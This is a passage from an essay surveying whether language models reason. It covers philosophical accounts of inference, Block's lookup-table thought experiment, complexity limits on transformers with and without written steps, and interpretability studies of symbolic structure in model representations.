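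Block says this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. We stop admiring the man once we learn his method, even though his moves haven't changed.

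One can defend the broad definition by pointing out that it requires novel problems, and nothing is novel to this machine because every reply is already on its tapes. I think this defence succeeds, but it relies on a fact about what the machine contains, which we can't learn from the conversation alone.

The definition also has to exclude answers stored anywhere in the system, whatever their origin. Block notes that the machine would be just as unintelligent if its tapes had come into existence by a cosmic accident, in which case it would have no training material.

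A more common reply is that the table is physically impossible. Block himself calculates that if there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible strings. The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block answers that a definition has to hold in every case we can coherently describe, so a physically impossible machine can still refute a claim about what intelligence is.

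The size of the table matters more if we treat behaviour as evidence. Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) sets out the argument that a program small enough to exist cannot have stored every conversation, so explaining its success would mean supposing that it represents concepts and can learn and reason. Aaronson finds this interesting but does not base a view about minds on it. Rothschild's point about the shortage of training text has the same form. Both arguments support using correct answers as a test for reasoning, but by inferring something about the process behind the answers.

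Other replies put the process into the definition openly. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) describes a proposal by David Dowe that a machine should pass Turing's test and also have a compressed representation of its subject. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) turns a similar idea into a score, which for a table with m entries of b bits each is

log₂ m / (m × b)

A table with 1,024 entries of 100 bits scores 10 / 102,400, or about 0.0001, and the score falls as the table grows. Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly without a search in which the work multiplies at every step. Block replied that Dennett was conceding his point by placing a condition on internal processing. Block was right, but the condition is weak because it rules out only one way of producing answers, whereas the narrow definition prescribes how every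 step must work.

The size argument also doesn't rule out smaller machines. Block suggests combining a modest store of conversations with tricks like Weizenbaum's, and Chollet's table of similar situations needs no entry for the exact question. Kambhampati's "approximate retrieval" is a similar possibility. Such a machine could exist and give some correct answers that nobody had stored. A tester could expose it by giving it problems further and further from what it has seen, through the grades of novelty, to find out where its answers get worse.

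Block also imagines a computer that calculates the path of every particle in your body and so predicts what you would type. It would answer new questions as well as you do, with no stored replies, so conditions on storage do not exclude it. He suspects it would not be intelligent, but admits that his argument is incomplete. A defender of the broad definition can accept that this machine reasons. Anyone who denies this has to add a further condition on how the answers are produced.

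### Deep Blue and AlphaFold

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue is a difficult case for defining reasoning as correct answers to new problems. It beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching through possible moves and replies and choosing the move that left it best off against strong play. Many of the positions it faced were new, and its moves were good enough to win. Chollet says that researchers learned almost nothing about human thought from it, and that the program and the knowledge behind it could be applied only to similar board games.

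Deep Blue is an odd example for supporters of the narrow definition to use, because it applied exact rules to symbols at every step. It was reasoning on Lawrence and Maasch's account. People who hesitate to call it reasoning must think it lacked something other than rules, most likely breadth.

AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structures, is a clearer test of this definition. It makes useful predictions about proteins whose structures nobody had determined. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Quanta Magazine that it relies on "incredibly complex statistical associations" that nobody has identified but that seem to work. If giving correct answers to new problems is enough for reasoning, then AlphaFold reasons, and a good weather model might too.

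Defenders of this definition can answer that neither program is general. Rothschild requires good inferences across many domains, and he observes that game-playing programs need far more practice than people do at each new game. This reply adds no condition on how a system reaches its answers, since we can measure breadth from behaviour alone. It also explains why a language model that discusses many subjects seems a better candidate for reasoning than AlphaFold.

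However, breadth alone is easy to fake. Someone could combine Deep Blue, AlphaFold and a thousand other specialised programs, with a switch that sends each question to the right one. But Rothschild expects a general reasoner to combine information from different domains in a single inference. The combined system would have no program for deciding, for example, whether a chess player with a particular illness should accept a draw before her medicine wears off.

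The generality reply therefore works as a definition of general reasoning, but it does not rule out that AlphaFold reasons about proteins. A person who could think clearly about chess and nothing else would be a poor general reasoner, but we would still say she reasoned about chess. To deny that AlphaFold reasons about proteins, we would have to point to something about how it reaches its answers.

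## Philosophical accounts of inference, and what they say of language models

Philosophers who write about inference have mostly had people in mind. They ask what has to happen for someone to count as having inferred a conclusion from a premise. In an example from *What is inference?* (Boghossian, 2012), you wake up and recall that it rained last night. You know that if it rained last night, the streets are wet, so you conclude that the streets are wet. Philosophers disagree about what makes this an inference, and so about whether a machine could do the same.

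### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Boghossian's answer is the **taking condition**: you must take your premises to support your conclusion, and draw the conclusion because of that. His later paper, *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018), describes a depressive who, whenever he thinks that he is having fun, goes on to think that there is much suffering in the world. The content of the first thought causes the second, but he does not treat his fun as a reason to believe in the suffering. He has only associated two thoughts, so we would not accuse him of a bad inference.

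We seldom notice ourselves taking one thing to support another. Boghossian replies that we usually do this tacitly, just as people unlock a phone without thinking about the steps they first learned explicitly. We can always put "so" before the conclusion, which is the sign that we take the premises to support it. He counts children as inferring because they understand "so" early.

The taking condition also has to avoid a regress that Lewis Carroll described in 1895. If taking the premises to support the conclusion were another premise, the thinker would need a further act of taking to connect it to the conclusion, and so on. Boghossian answers that in basic cases the support strikes the thinker as evident. It can then guide her without another inference, much as a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to his left can act on that intention without a deduction.

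He writes, "Clearly, 'machine inferences' are out". He is concerned with inference for which we hold the thinker responsible, and when a machine goes wrong, we at best blame its designers, builders or users. He excludes animals and the human visual system on similar grounds.

Boghossian wrote this in 2018, before machines could defend a conclusion in conversation, but his reason would apply to today's models too. It concerns whom we blame, though, and does little to explain how a machine gets from premises to conclusion. Even if nobody should hold a language model responsible, it may still take its premises to support its conclusions. Its use of "so" is weak evidence that it does, because the word is common in its training text and the model would produce it either way.

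Some philosophers doubt that even people meet the condition. In *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, Smithies argues that the condition cannot explain all the knowledge we ordinarily think we gain by inference. Melis keeps a weaker version in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, drawing partly on empirical research to outline an unreflective kind of taking. A condition of that sort would be easier for a machine to meet.

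### Following a rule

John Broome's account is closer to Lawrence and Maasch's definition. In his example, from Broome, in *Practical Reasoning and Inference*, you believe that if platypuses lay eggs they are not mammals. You then see a platypus laying an egg, and the two beliefs cause you to believe that platypuses are not mammals. (They are, but the fault lies in the premise.)

Reasoning requires more than one belief causing another. In *Responses*, Broome (2016) imagines that you see the sun setting behind a tree on a hilltop, and this makes you remember that a building once stood there. One belief has caused another, but you haven't reasoned. In the platypus example, you reason because you operate on the contents of your beliefs by following a rule, modus ponens. You can follow the rule without being able to state it, just as you can speak grammatically without being able to state the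 rules of grammar.

The rule need not be correct either. Someone who follows the rule of affirming the consequent is still reasoning, but incorrectly. For Broome, reasoning is correct if and only if the rule is correct. A rule for forming beliefs is correct, roughly, if the premises support the conclusion. For intentions, the correct rules are the ones we may rationally follow. For example, if you intend to go to a conference and believe you can't go without registering, you may derive an intention to register.

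Broome thinks following a rule takes more than regular behaviour. Suppose a pupil answers "1004" when asked to add 1000 and 2. She may have picked a number at random because she thinks addition stops at 1000. Or she may think she is adding correctly, in which case the answer seems right to her. By this Broome means that she recognises that her answer could be wrong and that it would make sense to check.

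This is real rule-following only if an answer that seems right to her can still be wrong by her own rule. Broome bases the standard on what he calls her steady disposition. The correct answer is the one that would come up most often, and seem right, if she did the sum several times.

Broome's account helps with the system that applies modus ponens correctly 99 times in 100. Lawrence and Maasch's formal definition does not distinguish this system from one that perfectly follows a worse rule. On Broome's account, the system follows modus ponens with occasional slips, as long as it is also disposed to treat its wrong results as mistakes.

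We can measure how stable a language model's answers are by asking it the same question many times, as DeepSeek's evaluators did with R1-Zero. It is harder to tell whether an answer seems right to a model. Reasoning models recheck their work and sometimes change their answers, which is at least how a system would behave if it recognised that it might be wrong.

Broome also requires the thinker to have attitudes, such as beliefs, and to operate on their contents. He writes only about conscious reasoning, though he supposes that unconscious reasoning exists. On his account, a language model with the right dispositions would reason, at least unconsciously, if it had beliefs, but stable answers without beliefs would not be enough.

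### Rules built into the architecture

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, object to Boghossian's starting with conscious, deliberate thought. They cite an experiment in which people read a statement of the form "if p then q" for two and a half seconds. The experimenters then flashed p for a twentieth of a second, too briefly for anyone to be aware of it, and this made q easier to process. Flashing q instead did not make p easier to process, although the conditional had mentioned both. Associations tend to run in both directions, so the result looks like unconscious modus ponens rather than association.

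To cover such cases, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum define a **bare inferential transition**. A step from one mental state to another is inferential if three conditions hold:

- both states have parts arranged in a structure, as sentences do;
- a rule built into the system's architecture leads from the first to the second because of their structure;
- nothing else intervenes to produce the step.

Someone who thinks that Bertha is a brown cow will also tend to think that Bertha is a cow. This inference follows the rule that anything that is an AN is an N, where A is an adjective and N is a noun, so the same rule applies to a red bus. A system wired to go from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet" would not be inferring, because its rule depends on rain and streets rather than on form.

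A rule is built into the architecture if the system would follow it whenever nothing interfered, so a thinker can have the rule and still make mistakes. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum imagine someone who reasons by modus ponens until a blow to the head makes him conclude that Bob Dylan is Jesus. They call this an error of performance, rather than a sign that his rule was always "modus ponens, except when hit on the head", because the blow acts on the brain, a level below his thoughts. Similarly, when the sampling procedure picks an unlikely token and spoils a language model's proof, one could say that the network may have had the right rule, since sampling is a separate procedure.

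This account also answers the triviality objection to the narrow definition. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require the rule to be sensitive to the structure of the representations, so a transition doesn't qualify just because someone can describe it as following a rule. This requirement excludes the machine that looks up whole questions in a table. Their account is the closest of those here to the narrow definition, except that it allows for slips.

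On this account, language models infer if they have structured representations and that structure drives their steps. A later section covers the evidence on both conditions. A model with structured representations might still move between them by association. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum give the example of someone who eats a banana every morning and spends the evening looking forward to it. The thought "I will eat a banana tomorrow" may come to trigger "I will eat something yellow tomorrow" through repetition, without any inference.

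### Judging by similarity

*How LLMs Might Think* summarises Cameron Buckner's account of inference, which starts from animals. Lions don't usually hunt giraffes, because giraffes can kick, but some lions in the Selous Game Reserve have learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed is safe to attack. A lioness there sees a giraffe, judges that the situation is like ones that went well before, and acts on that judgement. Buckner counts this as a minimal case of inference. The lioness categorises by similarity and follows no formal rule, but her judgement is flexible, since she treats a giraffe as prey in the riverbed and as dangerous elsewhere.

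Buckner's account is the easiest of these for a language model to satisfy. By this standard, a model that recognised a new problem as similar to earlier ones in relevant ways, and adapted its answer to the differences, would plausibly be inferring. Kambhampati's "approximate retrieval" might then count as a modest kind of inference, and AlphaFold might qualify too.

Buckner can allow this because he treats inference as a refined form of association, not as something sharply separate from it. His account fits the narrow definition poorly, since judging that two cases are alike is very different from applying a rule exactly. It also differs from the broad definition. On his account, the lioness infers even when she is wrong, and a machine that looked up correct answers in a table would not be inferring, because it would not be judging similarity.

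### The argument from rationality

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, approach the matter from another direction. They argue that language models do not think at all, from which it would follow that they do not infer. The argument has two premises:

1. If language models think, they are rational.
2. If language models think, they are not rational.

Both claims can be true only if language models do not think. Stoljar and Zhang call a thinker rational when most of its inferences are correct. An inference is correct when its starting beliefs entail or confirm the belief it ends with.

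The case for premise 2 is that all of a model's evidence is about words. Suppose a model believes that the word "wet" often follows "the streets are", and infers from this that the streets are wet. The first belief is about English, so it hardly supports a conclusion about streets. If all of a model's inferences were like this, almost none would be correct.

The model's conclusions may also be about words. Stoljar and Zhang accept this possibility, but answer that the model would then at best make correct inferences about tokens. By their own definition, however, a system whose inferences about tokens are mostly correct is rational, so premise 2 would be false. They could then conclude only that models do not think about the world.

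One can also deny that a model's evidence is only about words. Someone who knows Australia only from books still has beliefs about the country, because what people write about a place depends partly on what it is like. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, survey several theories of representation and argue that language models meet key conditions for having internal representations. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's output could have literal meaning only if the model had certain intentions, which it cannot plausibly have. The comparison with a reader of books about Australia does not answer this argument, because the reader has such intentions.

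In support of premise 1, Stoljar and Zhang imagine a creature none of whose beliefs ever supports another. They say it would be better to conclude that the creature isn't a thinker than to call it an extraordinarily irrational one. They allow for ordinary human bias, since the premise requires only that thinkers be rational by and large.

The philosophers Joseph Gottlieb, Ethan Kemp and Matthew Trager attack this premise in *How LLMs Might Think*. They argue that to be irrational is to make incorrect inferences, which are still inferences, and that to make inferences is to think. So if language models are irrational, they think. A mathematics teacher who finds a bad step in a pupil's work concludes that the pupil inferred badly, not that the pupil made no inference.

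They add that the rival theories of inference all allow for bad inferences. Someone can wrongly take a premise to support a conclusion, and a mind could have the fallacy of affirming the consequent built into its architecture. If a storm leaves the sand slightly too thin to trap the giraffe, the lioness will still judge it safe to attack and will get kicked.

This reply is right about single inferences, but premise 1 is about a thinker's inferences as a whole. A wrong note is still part of a performance of a sonata, yet someone who never plays a right note is not playing the sonata. Stoljar and Zhang can likewise say that bad inferences count as inferences only in a thinker who also makes good ones. On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, however, a mind whose only built-in rule was a fallacy would infer constantly and badly. Premise 1 therefore looks doubtful on their account, though it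 would survive on a view that makes rationality part of having beliefs.

### Whether models only associate

Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager argue that if language models think, they probably do so by association alone, without inferring. They distinguish being irrational, which means inferring badly, from being arational, which means not inferring at all. An arational mind could still think, if all its thinking were association.

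Their argument relies on a test that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also use, which is to see what it takes to change a transition. If you learn that bananas are really red and that you were tricked into thinking otherwise, you will stop inferring that something is yellow because it is a banana. Associations do not respond to evidence in this way. Someone who vomits after eating lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, will feel sick at the smell of it even after learning that poison in the fish caused the vomiting.

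Psychologists know two ways to break an association. In **extinction**, one half of the pair keeps turning up without the other, as when a dog hears a bell again and again and gets no food. In **counterconditioning**, the old response acquires the opposite value, as when a shock collar teaches a dog not to leave the yard. The argument is then:

1. If a transition can be changed directly only by extinction or counterconditioning, and not by giving reasons, it is probably associative.
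2. The transitions of language models can be changed directly only by extinction or counterconditioning, and not by giving reasons.
3. So, if language models make mental transitions, these are probably associative.

To defend premise 2, Gottlieb and colleagues describe four ways to change what a model does. One is to continue its training on text. A toy model trained only on the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will follow "sleep" with "furiously", but it will stop if its developers then train it on all of Wikipedia, where the two words rarely appear together. Another is to fine-tune it on human ratings. If people give low scores to the reply "that's a stupid question", the model stops producing it. Gottlieb and colleagues call the first change extinction and the second counterconditioning.

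A third way is to adjust settings such as temperature, which changes the output but does not target any particular transition. They compare this to electrodes that make you think of food whenever you do arithmetic, which would disturb inferences and associations alike. The remaining way is to talk to the model.

The comparison with conditioning fits the toy model well, but it is less convincing for large models. Suppose developers trained a model on a few news reports of the banana prank, and it then stopped calling bananas yellow in stories, recipes and quizzes unlike the reports. It would have changed its answers to match what the reports said, as we would expect from someone who had read and believed them, even though nobody had repeatedly shown it bananas without yellow.

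The way a system is trained also does not determine what it learns. A teacher can drill a pupil in long division just by marking answers right or wrong, and the pupil may still learn a rule. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager make a related point when they say that an associative network can in principle carry out non-associative mental processes. They could answer that the pupil would also respond to an explanation, whereas the model responds only to training. Premise 2 then depends on whether the model responds to explanations in conversation.

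### When a model accepts a correction

Suppose a model writes that Baltimore is the capital of Texas. The user replies that Baltimore is not in Texas, and the model changes its answer to Austin. The user appears to have given a reason, and the model appears to have responded to it.

Gottlieb and colleagues discuss a model whose prompt maps 1 to 3, 2 to 5 and 3 to 7, and which answers that 4 maps to 9. They grant that this looks like learning and not much like association, but they deny that the answer is a response to a reason.

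Their main argument is about belief. A fact can be a good reason for doing something without being the reason someone does it. Health is a reason to eat vegetables, but a child may eat them only to please her parents. For a fact to be someone's own reason, that person has to believe it. Gottlieb and colleagues hold that any beliefs a model has are standing states stored in its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. A conversation doesn't change the weights. They conclude that the model cannot come to believe what the user tells it, so the user's message cannot be its reason for changing the answer.

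The weak point in the argument is the step from the claim that a model's weights are fixed to the claim that it forms no new beliefs. People with severe amnesia may be unable to form lasting memories and still follow a conversation. Suppose such a person says that Baltimore is the capital of Texas. If you tell him that Baltimore is not in Texas, he can withdraw the claim, even though he will have forgotten the exchange by the afternoon. It would be odd to deny that he responded to a reason, since he made a judgement that lasted long enough for him to correct himself.

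At the start of their paper, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager count passing judgements of this kind as thoughts, but their argument about conversation considers only standing beliefs. A language model has somewhere to keep a passing judgement, because the user's message stays in the text the model reads, and the numbers the network computes for each token change with that text. These numbers might or might not amount to a judgement, but the fixed weights don't rule this out.

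Fixed weights are also compatible with rational revision as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe it. When you learn that bananas are red, you gain a new premise, but modus ponens remains in your architecture. A system that responds to reasons can therefore keep its rules and change only its premises. In a language model, the weights might hold the rules and the conversation might supply the premises.

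Gottlieb and colleagues consider a less demanding proposal, that a message gives a model a reason by directing its attention to the relevant part of the text. In transformers, the networks behind these models, attention is the mechanism that determines how much each token affects the others. The philosopher Susanna Siegel holds that we can assess attention as rational or irrational only when the conclusion of an inference controls it, as when a prejudiced employer concentrates on the wrong lines of a CV. Gottlieb and colleagues conclude from this that we would have to know whether a model makes inferences before we could tell whether its attention is of the right kind.

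They conclude that conversation at best leaves the evidence unchanged. But premise 2 is that giving reasons does not change a model's transitions, and we have no grounds for asserting this if we cannot tell whether it does. As it stands, the argument makes pure association a serious possibility but does not show that it is probable.

The correction about Baltimore does not prove that the model responded to a reason either, since an associative system also reacts differently when its input changes. A dog can learn to salivate at a bell alone but not at a bell accompanied by a light, and we would not say that the light gives the dog a reason. A model's training text contains many exchanges in which someone objects and the other person backs down, so an objection might trigger a new answer whether or not the objection is sound.

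We can separate these possibilities by varying the objection. If the user says that Baltimore can't be the capital because its name has nine letters, a model that responds to reasons should not change its answer for that reason. If the user wrongly objects to a correct answer, the model should defend it, or at least ask for evidence. A good correction should also affect other answers that depend on it, so a model that accepts that Baltimore is not in Texas should withdraw its earlier claim that you can drive from there to Dallas without leaving the state. The pattern should also hold for invented places, as with the nonsense words "wug" and "dax".

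## Whether the networks can carry out symbolic steps, and whether they do

Some researchers think the kind of machine a language model is shows that it does not reason, whatever it has learned. Bertram Højer makes this argument in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*. A model has a finite vocabulary and can read at most some number L of tokens at once. For any text up to that length, it computes a fixed set of probabilities for the next token. Mathematicians call this mapping from text to probabilities a Markov kernel. They call the process of generating text with it a Markov chain of order L, because the probabilities for each new token depend only on the last L tokens.

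Training adjusts this map until its probabilities match the training text as closely as possible, and this goal doesn't require the model's output to be logical. If a model's conclusions often follow from their premises, Højer attributes this to regularities in the data. Standard definitions of reasoning involve thinking logically and systematically, so he concludes that they don't fit language models. He prefers the term "inference", in the statistical sense.

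The mathematical description is accurate, but it also fits machines that clearly follow rules. The system that concluded in three steps that the bus would be late is also a Markov process, because its next state depends only on its current beliefs, evidence and rules. Its probabilities are all 0 or 1, and every step is an exact application of modus ponens.

A Markov kernel specifies which probabilities go with each text, but not how a machine computes them. A table of all these probabilities would be far too large to exist, like Block's table of conversations. The network must therefore get them another way, and the dispute about reasoning is over how it does so.

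The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which we can explain an intelligent system, and *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) applies them to this debate. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level covers the representations and processes it uses, and the implementation level covers their physical form. Explaining why birds can fly by aerodynamics is compatible with explaining how they do it by their feathers, muscles and bones. Likewise, a network that maps texts to probabilities might or might not do so by applying rules to symbols.

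In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) reach a conclusion like Højer's about abduction. They describe language models as having a stochastic (random) core and an abductive appearance. In one example, Alice finds Bob unconscious on the kitchen floor beside a spilt cup of coffee. A model's answer is that he may have slipped on the coffee or fainted and dropped the cup, and that slipping is plausible. Floridi and colleagues argue that the model only reproduces the form of explanations in its training text, even though the answer looks like inference to the best explanation. On their account, a person who sees smoke infers a real fire, while the model writes "fire" because the two words often occur together.

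Randomness is weak evidence for this conclusion. Floridi and colleagues themselves point out that whether a process is random can depend on how we describe it. If Jones wears a suit exactly when his morning coin toss lands heads, his clothes look random to his colleagues but not to anyone who has seen the coin. Similarly, chance enters a language model only at the sampling step. Their better evidence, which concerns the process itself, is that models sometimes solve a puzzle and then fail a slightly altered version. Later sections examine such failures.

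Both arguments are versions of the common objection that a language model only predicts the next token. But predicting the next token is a task that different methods can perform. To predict what follows "4,817 × 6,203 =", a program could look up the product, estimate it or carry out long multiplication.

Højer's measurements are more useful than his conclusion. Suppose a rule such as modus ponens leads from a text x to a continuation y. His first measure, δ, is how far the model's probability for y falls below 1. If the text gives the premises about the river and the bridge and ends with "so the bridge is", and the model gives "shut" a probability of 0.98, then δ is 0.02. His second measure, ε, is how far the probabilities move when someone rewrites the text without changing its logic, for example by swapping the premises. If "shut" drops to 0.90 and "open" gains the difference, ε is 0.08.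 A system that applied modus ponens exactly would score zero on both. The two measures therefore test what the narrow definition predicts, although Højer thinks they show only how stable the map is.

He adds that nobody knows whether language models can enforce logical structure even in principle. Complexity theory, the study of what different kinds of machine can compute, provides much of the answer.

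### What one forward pass can compute

Theorists often describe a computation as a circuit of simple gates, such as AND, OR and NOT. The circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. A threshold gate, which is more powerful than these simple gates, counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the total with a fixed number. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that threshold circuits of fixed depth can compute anything that a transformer can compute in one forward pass. A longer text makes the circuit wider but no deeper. The class of problems that such circuits can solve is called TC⁰.

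The proof assumes that the network stores each number with limited precision. The number of bits can grow only with the logarithm of the text's length, so it roughly doubles when the text goes from a thousand tokens to a million. A number can then identify any position in the text, but it can't store the whole text. Real models are more restricted, because their precision doesn't grow with the text's length.

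A transformer's fixed depth limits it when each step needs the result of the one before. We can picture the bus example as a map, with a point for each statement and an arrow for each conditional. We can then work out whether the bus will be late by checking whether the arrows lead from "the river is high" to "the bus arrives late". This is trivial with three conditionals, but harder with thousands in random order, many leading nowhere. Theorists call this problem directed graph connectivity, and Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, include it among the problems that a transformer cannot solve in one pass. If the conditionals can also have several conditions, such as "if the bridge is shut and it is a weekday", the problem becomes Horn-clause satisfiability, which a transformer also cannot solve in one pass.

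A single pass therefore cannot apply modus ponens along arbitrarily long chains. This conclusion depends on standard conjectures about complexity classes and rules out only perfect solutions on sufficiently large inputs. The theorems don't specify how large, so a model might still solve every case it is given in practice.

Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that the limit comes from the same parallelism that makes transformers efficient to train. Transformers process all the tokens of a text in parallel, which makes it practical to train them on enormous amounts of text. Any equally parallel design would probably have similar limits.

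### What written steps add

Writing out intermediate steps relaxes the limit, because each new token becomes input to another pass through the network. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this helps for a problem n tokens long, assuming the same kind of conjectures hold.

| Number of written steps | What a transformer can then solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | At most slightly more, and still not directed graph connectivity |
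| Proportional to n | Any problem that a finite-state machine can solve |
| Proportional to n² | Directed graph connectivity as well |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary algorithm can solve in polynomial time |

A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time and stores only which of a fixed number of states it is in. Such a machine can track shuffled cups. Suppose five cups stand in the order ABCDE, and each move shifts three neighbouring cups one place to the right, with the last of the three going to the front. Moving the first three gives CABDE, moving the last three gives CAEBD, and moving the first three again gives ECABD. A model that writes down the order after each move has to work out only one small change per pass, while a model that must answer at once has to work out the combined effect of all the moves.

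Merrill and Sabharwal's proof for longer computations shows how a transformer can run any Turing machine, an abstract model of a computer in which a head reads and writes symbols on a tape, following a fixed table of rules. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine, recording the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction the head moved. To find the symbol now under the head, the network adds up the recorded moves to get the head's position, then uses attention to find the most recent token that records a write there. It then applies the rule for that state and symbol to produce the next token.

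This transformer only produces the next token, and it produces every token by applying a rule exactly to symbols. It meets the narrow definition of reasoning, so a machine that only predicts the next token isn't thereby ruled out as a reasoner. It also resolves Højer's doubt about what is possible in principle.

Merrill and Sabharwal used an idealised transformer in their proof. Its attention picks out certain tokens and ignores the others completely, whereas a real transformer gives every token at least some attention. They also changed some details of the design. They chose the network's weights for the proof, which, as they point out, does not show that training would ever produce such weights, but their limits on what a transformer can do apply however it is trained.

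*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests what trained models do. It defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth can reach on it. One of the paper's tasks resembles the cups, with 60 possible rearrangements of five objects. For long enough lists of moves, its ceiling is 1 in 60, the same as blind guessing. The paper proves that a transformer can't score above a task's ceiling when its chain of thought is replaced with text that doesn't depend on the chain's contents.

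They then trained small transformers on lists of 8 to 128 moves. Those that wrote out each step solved the task at every length, but fell to chance when the researchers erased the steps before the answer. Those that answered at once could handle only short lists, though adding layers let them handle longer ones. When the researchers erased the chains of thought that open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters wrote for competition mathematics problems, accuracy dropped by 52 to 82 percentage points.

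The small models therefore needed the written steps to succeed, but they might still have produced each step from memory. With 60 arrangements and 60 moves, there are only 3,600 cases to memorise. Researchers have to look inside a network to find out whether it applies rules to structured representations.

### How a network can bind words to positions

In cognitive science, the "binding problem" is how a network can represent the arrangement of a statement's parts as well as the parts themselves. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) investigates how language models solve it.

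A network represents words as vectors, which are lists of numbers. Suppose that "cats" is (1, 0), "dogs" is (0, 1) and "chase" is (1, 1). The simplest way to represent a sentence is to add up the vectors of its words. Both "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" then become (2, 2), so the sum doesn't record who chases whom.

Paul Smolensky, one of the paper's four authors, proposed a solution in 1990. His method pairs each word, or filler, with a role, such as subject or object, and both are vectors. The tensor product, written ⊗, combines the two by multiplying every number in the filler by every number in the role, which gives a grid. The sum of these grids represents the sentence. In this table, the subject role is (1, 0), the object role is (0, 1), the verb role is (1, 1), and a slash separates the two rows of each grid.

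| Role | Cats chase dogs | Dogs chase cats |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | cats: 1 0 / 0 0 | dogs: 0 0 / 1 0 |
| Verb | chase: 1 1 / 1 1 | chase: 1 1 / 1 1 |
| Object | dogs: 0 0 / 0 1 | cats: 0 1 / 0 0 |
| Total | 2 1 / 1 2 | 1 2 / 2 1 |

The totals now differ, and we can read the words back out. Subtracting the verb's grid from the first total leaves 1 0 / 0 1. The first column, (1, 0), is the subject, "cats", and the second column, (0, 1), is the object, "dogs". We had to know the verb because three roles don't fit independently into two dimensions. The language models that McCoy and colleagues studied have between 1,600 and 5,376 dimensions, which leaves far more room.

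The full formula for a representation is

W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

where fᵢ is a filler, rᵢ is its role, W is a matrix and b is a fixed vector. W and b can stretch, rotate and shift the result. A network's vectors could therefore have this structure even though nobody would notice it by looking at the numbers.

### Replacing the network's vectors with the formula

To test whether networks use this structure, McCoy and colleagues fit the formula to a network's own vectors, adjusting the fillers, roles, W and b to make the match as close as possible. They then replace the network's vectors with the formula's and let the rest of the network continue. If the network still gives the right output, the formula has captured the information the network was using.

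They first tried this on small networks that reverse lists of letters. With roles that count positions from both ends of the list, the outputs were correct at least 99.98 per cent of the time in all ten networks. When every letter had the same role, the replacement failed on these networks but worked on networks that sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the original order doesn't matter. The test can therefore fail, and it detects information about order when the task requires it.

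McCoy and colleagues then studied seven language models (Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b). They examined the vector for the full stop after a list or sentence, because the model has processed the whole of it by then. They trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the words from this vector, then gave it the formula's vector instead. The decoder correctly reconstructed every simple sentence, such as "The spy helped the poet", from either vector.

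On more complex sentences, the decoder was more accurate with vectors from the formula than with the model's own vectors, on which it had been trained. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, accuracy rose from 71 to 96 per cent. McCoy and colleagues think this is because the model's own vectors are a noisy version of the symbolic structure, while the formula provides a clean one.

A separate decoder can't show that the language model itself uses the structure. For that, the researchers turned to GPT-OSS alone, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, and gave it six tasks from four domains:

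- arithmetic, such as 7 + −6 × 3;
- logic, in the form of syllogisms;
- computer code, where the model predicts the output of a short Python program;
- language, where it puts sentences into the passive or the present tense, or turns them into questions.

This time they replaced the vectors for the input at every layer. The best version of the formula used roles specific to each task and let each token's vector carry information about the tokens before it. With these replacements, accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of the model's own on all six tasks, and the gap was largest in arithmetic.

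### Editing the structure

The formula is a sum, so researchers can change one part of a representation by subtracting one filler-role pair and adding another. In one test, GPT-OSS had to compute −2 + 3 × −4, which is −14. McCoy and colleagues edited its internal vectors to replace the 3 with an 8, which should change the model's answer to −34. Edits of this type worked 97.8 per cent of the time.

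Other edits moved words without changing them. When the researchers moved "polite" from the object to the subject in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the model behaved as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Moving adjectives this way worked 98 per cent of the time. Moving a relative clause worked about 96 per cent of the time, even though the verb inside it sometimes had to change from singular to plural in the output. The average success rate across 31 types of edit was 90.3 per cent.

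In two of the language tasks, McCoy and colleagues checked whether these edits change only the order of the words. Edits that respected grammatical structure usually worked, while edits that respected only word order usually failed.

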